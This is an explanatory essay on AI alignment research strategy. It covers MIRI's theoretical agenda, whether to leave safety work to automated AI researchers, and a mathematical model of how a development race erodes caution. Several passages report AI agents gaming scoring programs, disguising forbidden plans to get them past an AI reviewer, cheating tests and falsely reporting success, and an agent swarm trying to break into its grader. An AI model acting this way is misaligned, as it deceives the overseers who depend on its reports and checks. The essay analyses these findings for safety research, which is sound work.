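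The analogy is good evidence that a theory may guide engineers even if nobody can run it. It doesn't support the claim about focus, because people used Shannon's tree mostly to build programs that played better. Chess also has fixed rules that fit on a page, while nobody can write down the rules of the situations a general AI will meet. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they argued that people shouldn't accept this order where mistakes can kill people. Modern AI is a clear example of this order, since developers trained very capable systems without an accepted theory of why the training works.

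### Starting from the systems people already have

In 2016 another group took the opposite approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, described five problems that people could study in existing machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The others were harmful side effects, dangerous exploration, handling conditions unlike those in training, and supervising systems whose work people can't fully check.

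MIRI published a second agenda the same year and planned to give it about half of its research time. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the agenda was for the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and grows fairly directly out of existing machine learning. In one example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. Researchers might train the robot to notice that its training didn't settle whether cats are food, and to ask. Or they might train it to use cautious concepts, so that when in doubt it assumes that something isn't food.

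The three agendas overlap a good deal. MIRI matched up their topics, and the table shows one rough correspondence.

| Agenda | Where to start | Its version of a shared problem |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | The long-term problems that people understand least | Define what it means for an agent that is part of the world to pursue a goal in that world |
| MIRI, 2016 | Problems that matter if advanced AI grows out of current machine learning | Train a system to pursue goals about its surroundings instead of its sensor readings |
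| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | The long-term problems that are easiest to connect to present systems | Stop a learning system from earning reward without doing the task |

An experimenter who studies reward hacking can find out within weeks that an idea doesn't work. But more people will probably be working on the same problem, because businesses also want systems that follow instructions, and her results are more likely to improve a product. A theorist working on the 2014 version has fewer competitors, and her results don't depend on the current design, but she can be wrong for years without an experiment that would reveal the mistake.

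### The objection that theory has to wait for systems

The preference for experiments rests on a more general claim that safety theory and capability have to develop together, because researchers learn which questions matter by watching what systems do and which methods work by trying them. On this view, people who theorize too far ahead will mostly answer questions that never come up.

Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given the objection its strongest recent form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. He compared addressing their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers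 can learn an enormous amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei was discussing a slowdown and did not mention MIRI's theory. His comparison counts more against early experiments than against early theory. Researchers studying the Löbian obstacle did not experiment on models, so the weakness of the models in 2014 could not have spoiled their results. They were handicapped instead by having no observations at all.

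Biologists learned much of what they know about genes from bacteria, and it applies to humans, but they could not have learned about jealousy that way. A funder should therefore ask, about each alignment problem, whether simple systems already have it. Reward hacking already occurs in simple systems. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. This very simple program met its target in a way its designers had not intended. Simple systems do not deliberately deceive, because a system needs some model of what its overseers believe before it can set out to mislead them.

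Amodei's essay contains evidence that early work on the simpler problem was worthwhile. One of the two developments that convinced him to slow down was a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei and his coauthors had described that kind of cheating ten years earlier, when the systems that did it were harmless.

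MIRI answered this kind of doubt long before Amodei's essay. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein considered whether their work might turn out to be irrelevant. They replied that anyone who works in advance takes that risk, and that the choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the relevant theory at the last minute. They thought people who held back were biased by a fear of wasted effort.

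MIRI gave a better argument in a 2018 update by Soares, that capabilities research doesn't have to wait for understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence, and developers could reach advanced AI in a similar way, by trying many variations and keeping whatever works. If so, theory won't keep pace with capability unless somebody works on it separately.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the understanding to arrive by itself, but it doesn't show that researchers can reach it before they have systems to study. The choice Soares and Fallenstein offered in 2014 also left out a middle course, which is to wait until systems are informative and then work very hard. Amodei recommends something close to this. Whether it can succeed depends on how much of the work people must do in sequence. Soares expected a lot of it to be sequential, and if he was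 right, an extra year or two late in the process will not be enough.

### What MIRI's research produced

MIRI's best-known theoretical result, logical induction, dates from 2016 and addresses another of the six topics, how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knows the definition of pi should also know every digit. But someone who hasn't computed a very distant decimal digit can sensibly assign a 10 percent chance that it is a 7.

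A logical inductor is an algorithm that produces such probabilities and improves them over time. It treats them as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the algorithm kept pricing a 7 at 20 percent for digit after digit of pi, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting against sevens, so the price has to move toward 10 percent.

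MIRI did not expect machine learning researchers to use this result, and said they weren't. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. He called such progress "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI also listed among its contributions several new decision theories and an early statement of the problem of corrigibility, which is how to design an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

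Turning theory into software was slower. MIRI tried to put an idea about self-reference into HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. In replies to outside reviewers, hosted on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, MIRI wrote that this had been slow going because HOL had many rough edges.

In 2017 MIRI changed direction and began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network little by little to improve its score, and the result is hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a foundation that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Its researchers would test their intuitions by building software. They also believed that more of the new work could be divided among many engineers, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up the old work.

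### Spillover and secrecy

By 2018 MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its results by default, partly because it feared helping capabilities research. Soares explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish an alignment insight of that type. Probability theory can't recognize cats in pictures on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so an alignment insight of that type might do more for capability than for safety.

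Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which type an insight would be, since nobody knows what ideas will follow from it in five or ten years. If he is right, a funder can't apply the test for focus very reliably when she most needs it. But he also pointed out that the danger matters less if advanced AI is close, because new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it.

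As MIRI expected, secrecy made it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism, and show donors that the work deserved support. It also means other researchers can learn very little from what went wrong next.

### MIRI's verdict and its change of strategy

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

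This verdict applies only to the directions that MIRI began in 2017, not to theoretical research as a whole. Work in the style of the 2014 agenda continued. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published a new way to model the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis the reasoner has considered may be wrong.

MIRI (2024) later announced a larger change. Policy and communications had become its main priorities, a shift it had begun in 2023 to get governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem probably requires. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected, and the public had been more willing to listen.

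MIRI (2024) reported that its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. A surprised reader of MIRI's newsletter wrote that the benefit of a pause lies in what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring the research that would fill it.

The change of strategy doesn't mean that starting early was a mistake. In fall 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. A team that expects AGI in nine years should stop relying on theory that needs another ten, even if it was right to start that work in 2014.

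### Which early ideas people still use

Researchers are still working on the problem of trusting a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Such agents avoid the obstacle that held up the earlier work. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful in 2014, when they wrote that many of the difficulties carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic.

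Demski and colleagues then sketch what a positive result might look like. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, so it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. They assume that only the agent's outward behavior affects how well it does. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, another plan then produces the same behavior without rewriting. So the agent never has a positive reason to change itself, and whatever safety properties it began with should last.

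In the simplest version, however, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. It never has to judge a later self whose choices it can't foresee, so the result doesn't address the hard part of the problem. When the agent decides one step at a time, Demski and colleagues must also assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself. They admit that this comes close to assuming the trust they set out to explain. They also write that theorems of this kind are still far from offering significant practical advice.

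*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues for a 2026 machine learning conference, is about coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this type favored the versions that scored best on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well it will keep improving itself, so the highest-scoring version may not be the best one to build on.

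The paper's title refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. As in chess, an ideal that nobody can run in practice has guided an approximation that works, and in both cases the purpose was capability. The result also weakens the case that the successor problem is focused. A developer who cares only about capability can't just test ten successors and keep the best one, and would therefore also benefit from a theory of how to judge them.

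In comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave a personal assessment of the organization's whole record. The employee called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that a big speculative research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An employee is likely to favor MIRI, which makes the praise less credible and the admission of failure more credible.

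### How far one program's record can settle the matter

The record so far favors Amodei on solutions. The 2014 agenda produced real mathematics, but developers still can't use its theorems about successor systems as a guide, and the attempt to replace gradient descent failed. MIRI did better at choosing problems. In 2014 it was already writing about systems that game their objectives, resist correction or help build their own successors, and developers in 2026 have to worry about all three.

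It is unclear whether a longer effort would have produced solutions. MIRI says agent foundations was its main research focus only from 2013 until the change in 2017. If the theory needed ten years of sequential work, four years could not have been enough. No large team has worked on it for ten years.

One failure is also weak evidence about long shots in general. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that programs like this have a 20 percent chance of success or a 2 percent chance. After one failure, her probability for the more hopeful view falls only from 50 percent to 45 percent. Three independent failures would bring it down to 35 percent. MIRI's projects were not independent, since they involved many of the same people and assumptions. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, many with similar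 backgrounds, and compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted.

The same reasoning suggests that a funder who still wants early theory should support several small groups that disagree about the basics, rather than one group with a single outlook. She can also ask each applicant to state the problem both in the chosen formalism and without it. If the applicant can't state it without the formalism, the problem may disappear when the mathematics or the design of AI changes. The successor problem passes this test because it can be stated without any logic, as the problem of how developers can tell whether a new model, trained partly by an older one, has kept the safety properties they checked in the older one.

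## How to decide what to leave to AI researchers

If AI systems will soon do research much faster than people can, a funder may have no reason to start slow theoretical work now, because AI researchers could later finish in months what would take people years. This is the strongest argument against starting early, and it has become harder to dismiss as AI companies automate more of their own research.

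### The case for waiting

OpenAI adopted the idea as its official plan in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work on aligning much smarter ones. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

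The plan is attractive because people would have to align only the first, roughly human-level system themselves. That is still a substantial job, because OpenAI's staff would have to train the system on tasks whose results are hard for them to judge, search it for hidden problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detect them.

Companies now set dates for such plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal on time. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization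 was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

AI labor is also cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an alignment research experiment in which human researchers earned $150 an hour, while each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees. At those prices, $150,000 buys 1,000 hours of human work or about 37,500 hours of AI work, excluding the cost of the computers that run the experiments.

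Suppose AI researchers who work ten times as fast as people arrive in March 2028. A team that starts an automatable project in January 2027 will have a 14-month head start, but the AI researchers will catch up in about six weeks. Starting early therefore gains the project only those six weeks, and few funders should pay 14 months of salaries for that.

### Why people can't hand over everything

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the work of designing later ones, provided that people could trust the early systems' research. They gave two reasons why people could not safely delegate all of this work.

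One reason is that developers who want a system to accept correction can't leave the design of that correction to a system with an incentive to deceive or manipulate them. In computer vision, the system's incentives match its developers', because seeing more accurately helps it achieve almost any goal.

The other reason is that people can't safely hand over a task before they understand it. For example, someone who didn't know Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, could only ask an AI system for "good ways to update probabilities" and would have no standard for judging the answer. Knowing the rule lets them ask for better and better approximations to it. Soares and Fallenstein also considered having a system work out what people would have wanted if they had understood the task better, but argued that people didn't yet know enough to set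 up even this indirect approach with confidence.

The argument from deception applies only if the AI researcher has an incentive to mislead people, and only where they have to trust its claims without checking them. A proof doesn't require this trust, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The argument from understanding applies even if the AI researcher is honest, because it may respond to a vague question by answering a different one without anyone noticing. The argument from understanding is the better reason to start now, because people can work on understanding a task before anyone builds the system that will perform it.

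### What a speed-up can save

Serial depth, the number of years S that a project needs however many people work on it, has so far counted only human work. It has two parts once AI can do some of the research:

S = H + A/k

A research program takes H + A/k years, where H is the years of sequential work that need human judgment, A is the years of work that AI can take over, and k is how many times faster AI does that work. If a ten-year program has H = 3, A = 7 and k = 10, it takes 3.7 years, and a larger k can't bring it below three.

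Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports, for example, that Claude, the company's AI model, was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that human code review had become a bottleneck.

The table shows how long a ten-year program takes for different values of H and k.

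| Years that need human judgment (H) | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.05 |

If H is 3 and k is 10, raising k to 100 saves less than eight months, while reducing H to 1 saves almost two years. Once AI researchers are about ten times as fast as people, a director learns more from a better estimate of H than from a better estimate of k.

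Surveys of staff give only a rough idea of H. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If H is 3, a ten-year program can go at most 3.3 times as fast (10 divided by 3), so a fourfold speedup would mean that these employees' projects need less human judgment than that. But someone can also produce four times as much by running several projects at once, which doesn't shorten any of them.

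H may also grow, because people have to check the AI's work. If they need one day to check work that would have taken them five days to do, automating seven years of work adds 1.4 years of checking, and the total rises from 3.7 years to 5.1.

If k is 10 and everyone waits until March 2028 to begin, the formula gives an end date of November 2031. If people spend the 14 months before March 2028 on the work that needs their judgment, the program ends in September 2030. A year of that work done early brings the end date forward by a full year, while a year of automatable work brings it forward by only five weeks. Some human work still has to come at the end, because nobody can judge a finished method before it exists.

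Another drawback of waiting is that AI researchers will speed up capabilities research too. Suppose dangerous AI and the method for aligning it are each ten years of sequential work away. Without AI help, they would arrive together. But if H is 1 for capabilities research and 3 for safety research, then with k = 10 the dangerous system arrives after 1.9 years and the method after 3.7.

The figures are invented, but there is good reason to expect a difference in that direction. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 post, points out that researchers learn fastest when they can try something, observe the outcome and adjust. A capabilities researcher can train a model and look at its score, but a safety researcher can't give a system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it takes it. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher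 Joe Carlsmith said that AI-driven progress on safety must, at every stage, either outpace or restrain AI-driven progress on capabilities. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety work will keep pace.

### How to sort the tasks

To use the formula, a director has to decide which tasks belong in H. For each task, she can ask how people would find out that a result was wrong. This is more useful than asking whether AI systems can do the task, because that answer changes every few months.

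In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sort research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do even if they can't say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. A director can use these distinctions to make a working list of tasks.

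| How people can check a result | Example | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks every step | Proof of a precisely stated theorem | AI, once people agree on the statement |
| A hidden test measures it | Training a model not to give in to users' mistaken beliefs | AI, while people design and guard the test |
| Experts can judge it and repeat the work | Study of what controls a model's persona | People and AI together |
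| Experts often misjudge it | Overall verdict on whether the next model is safe | People, with AI help on the parts |
| Only a dangerous trial would settle it | Whether a system would seize power if it could | People, who must first choose safer things to measure |

### Results that a computer can check

The case for waiting is strongest where a computer can check the result. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs could go 52 times faster.

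Mathematical proof is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that AI systems already make, and a human reader might miss the mistake. People can guard against this by having the AI write its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

Much of the work on MIRI's 2014 agenda was theoretical and consisted of proofs. When a conjecture is precisely stated, people don't have to trust the AI that proves it, so a funder has little reason to pay people to spend years on a proof that AI could find sooner.

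Choosing what to prove is harder to hand over. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. Nobody has defined a safe successor to an AI system as precisely as mathematicians have defined a prime number. A theorem about successors could be correct and still not describe any system that anyone will build, which was already the weakness of MIRI's work on formal proofs.

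### Results that a test can measure

AI systems have done well at alignment research when people gave them a score to improve. In April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's 2023 team, co-wrote the paper.

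The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the method closes the whole gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

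The agents also gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. They found new tricks after the researchers patched the setup.

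The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it. But Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it raised the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected they had applied it badly. Even if so, the method needed more work before it was usable, despite its high score in the laboratory.

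Chen and colleagues designed their August 2026 experiment to be harder to game. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. A separate program scored each result on three to five tests and multiplied the scores, so a method that failed to improve on any one test scored zero overall. The AI researchers never saw the questions and didn't know that a further test existed. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

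Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI researchers' best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

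That comparison favors the AI because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. It still shows that AI researchers can search through far more methods than people can. Starting from a human idea didn't help them, so for this type of task people may already contribute only by choosing the failures and building the tests.

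Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the AI researcher ran the same model again and hoped for a better score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The rate is low, but Soares and Fallenstein worried about an AI researcher misleading the reviewer meant to catch it, and the eight disguised plans are a small example of this. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

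Chen and colleagues ran an early test of the plan that OpenAI described in 2023, using one model to help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent in simulated audits, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on those same audits, which covered only the ten known failures.

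Nobody can build such a test for a failure nobody has noticed yet. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days. In the experiment, training with each method took about half an hour, so an AI researcher could try hundreds of ideas. It could try very few if each test took a week. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

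### Results that experts have to judge

AI researchers do much worse when there is no score to measure their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 in model fees, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

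The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but rejected them after weak tests on small datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. They finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

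Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample, although rerunning one question with an OpenAI model produced similar failures. The study dates from August 2026, and newer models may already do better. It still suggests that these agents lacked the judgment to recognize when an answer was good enough or when an approach had failed, and that judgment is a large part of H.

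Anthropic's data also support this. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the model's choice above the person's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, it rated the model's choice higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models are good at spotting some mistakes but can't yet replace a researcher who is choosing well. If the 64 percent figure keeps rising, H will shrink, and a director who assumes that research judgment will always require people will probably be wrong.

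Benchmark design matters most here, because AI researchers can work only on failures that somebody has learned to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents are not good enough at finding where an AI system has gamed its score. Directors therefore can't yet rely on AI to catch other AI researchers gaming their tests.

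### Results that nobody can judge well

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment work, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less optimistic about other kinds. Bowkis and colleagues explain how things could go wrong even if no AI researcher deliberately sabotages anything.

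At some point a developer must decide whether its next model is safe enough to use. The developer can't observe this directly, so it has to combine many indirect results, such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behavior, and studies of weaker models. Suppose there is initially an even chance that the new model has hidden aims, and ten studies look for them and find nothing. If each study would catch such a model half the time and the studies are independent, the chance of hidden aims falls to about 0.1 percent.

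Now suppose all ten studies depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 20 percent chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, none of the studies could have found anything. The chance of hidden aims is then about 17 percent, and it would still be about 17 percent after another 90 studies with the same assumption. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why faster research may not make the final decision any safer. AI researchers with the same training are particularly likely to share assumptions.

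Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Other mistakes will be strange ones that no careful person would make. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases. People can easily catch those errors because they know the tasks are impossible, but they won't have that advantage with most research questions.

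Human researchers share assumptions and miss errors too, and nobody has yet measured whether AI researchers are worse. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get another chance to discover the mistake.

### What people should still do now

Human researchers should spend most of their time stating problems and building tests. For each important safety property, a director can ask her team to write down what would count as success, how someone could fake it, and which result would show that the method had failed. She should then have other people try to break the test before any AI researcher sees it, and hold back one test until the end. Given the experience of Wen and colleagues, she should expect the AI researchers to find tricks that her staff missed.

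Research on how to check AI research also has to come first, because people can't safely leave it to the systems they want to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on finished projects whose answers are known but aren't in the AI's training data. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI help. Either exercise would give a director a measured error rate to rely on instead of a general feeling of trust.

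People should stay in charge of research on deception and on whether AI systems accept correction. AI systems can still write the code and prove the theorems, but people need to choose the question and interpret the results, because a system that deceives or resists correction may have an incentive to hide it.

There is little reason to hire people to repeat published experiments, prove well-stated theorems, or invent training methods one at a time for most known failures that already have good tests. Some people should still do this work in case fast AI researchers arrive late. If there is an 80 percent chance that they arrive in time and k is 10, a year of automatable work now saves an expected 0.28 years (0.8 × 0.1 plus 0.2 × 1), or a little over three months. A year of necessary human work saves much more, a full year.

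Junior researchers also need some of this work, because people learn to judge experiments partly by running them. A laboratory that automates every experiment in 2027 may have nobody able to judge the results in 2032. Training takes years, and faster AI researchers may not shorten it much.

Finally, a director can estimate H for her own field instead of relying on published studies. Whenever her team finishes a project, she can give the original question to AI researchers before publishing the answer, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and have the team grade their work. If the AI's work on some type of question passes several times in a row, she can move that type from H to A and reassign the people who worked on it.

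## How to calculate what a race does to caution

A safety method that is ready in time does no good if developers skip it to stay ahead. Carl Shulman, who helped raise this worry in 2010, later helped model it mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far self-interested teams would lower their safety standards to win.

### The rules of the race

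Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, under five rules:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
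- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of e is the largest risk of disaster a team would accept to win if a rival were otherwise certain to succeed.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, teams usually differ in skill by more than 1, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being the least careful.

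Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting a few precautions because the others had. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

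1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. A win is worth s on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains the team se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
3. If the team was going to win anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, teams take complete precautions.

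If e = 1 and μ = 2, a race between two teams has s = 2/2 = 1 and no risk of disaster. With five teams, s = 2/5 and the risk is 60 percent. The number of teams matters because a team's precautions only make a difference if it wins. Each team in a race of five wins a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by skipping them than it would in a race of two.

### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the same reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, this is x/n, so in a two-team race a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8. The weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose otherwise, while the strong team expects to win and has more to lose from a disaster.

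The strongest team still wins. With two teams and μ = 2, its capability averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the risk is 33 percent. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 1.67, but dividing that by five gives an average safety of only 0.33.

If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when μ is 2.

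| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity and fewer teams both reduce the risk. Less obviously, knowledge of capabilities can increase it, which Armstrong and colleagues called an information hazard. Not knowing any team's capability, even one's own, is never riskier than knowing, but sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public.

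### Why a lead buys caution

For anyone deciding whether a careful project should be ahead, the important result is the winner's safety when capabilities are public:

s = Δ/e

Here Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up, and s again can't exceed 1. The formula comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

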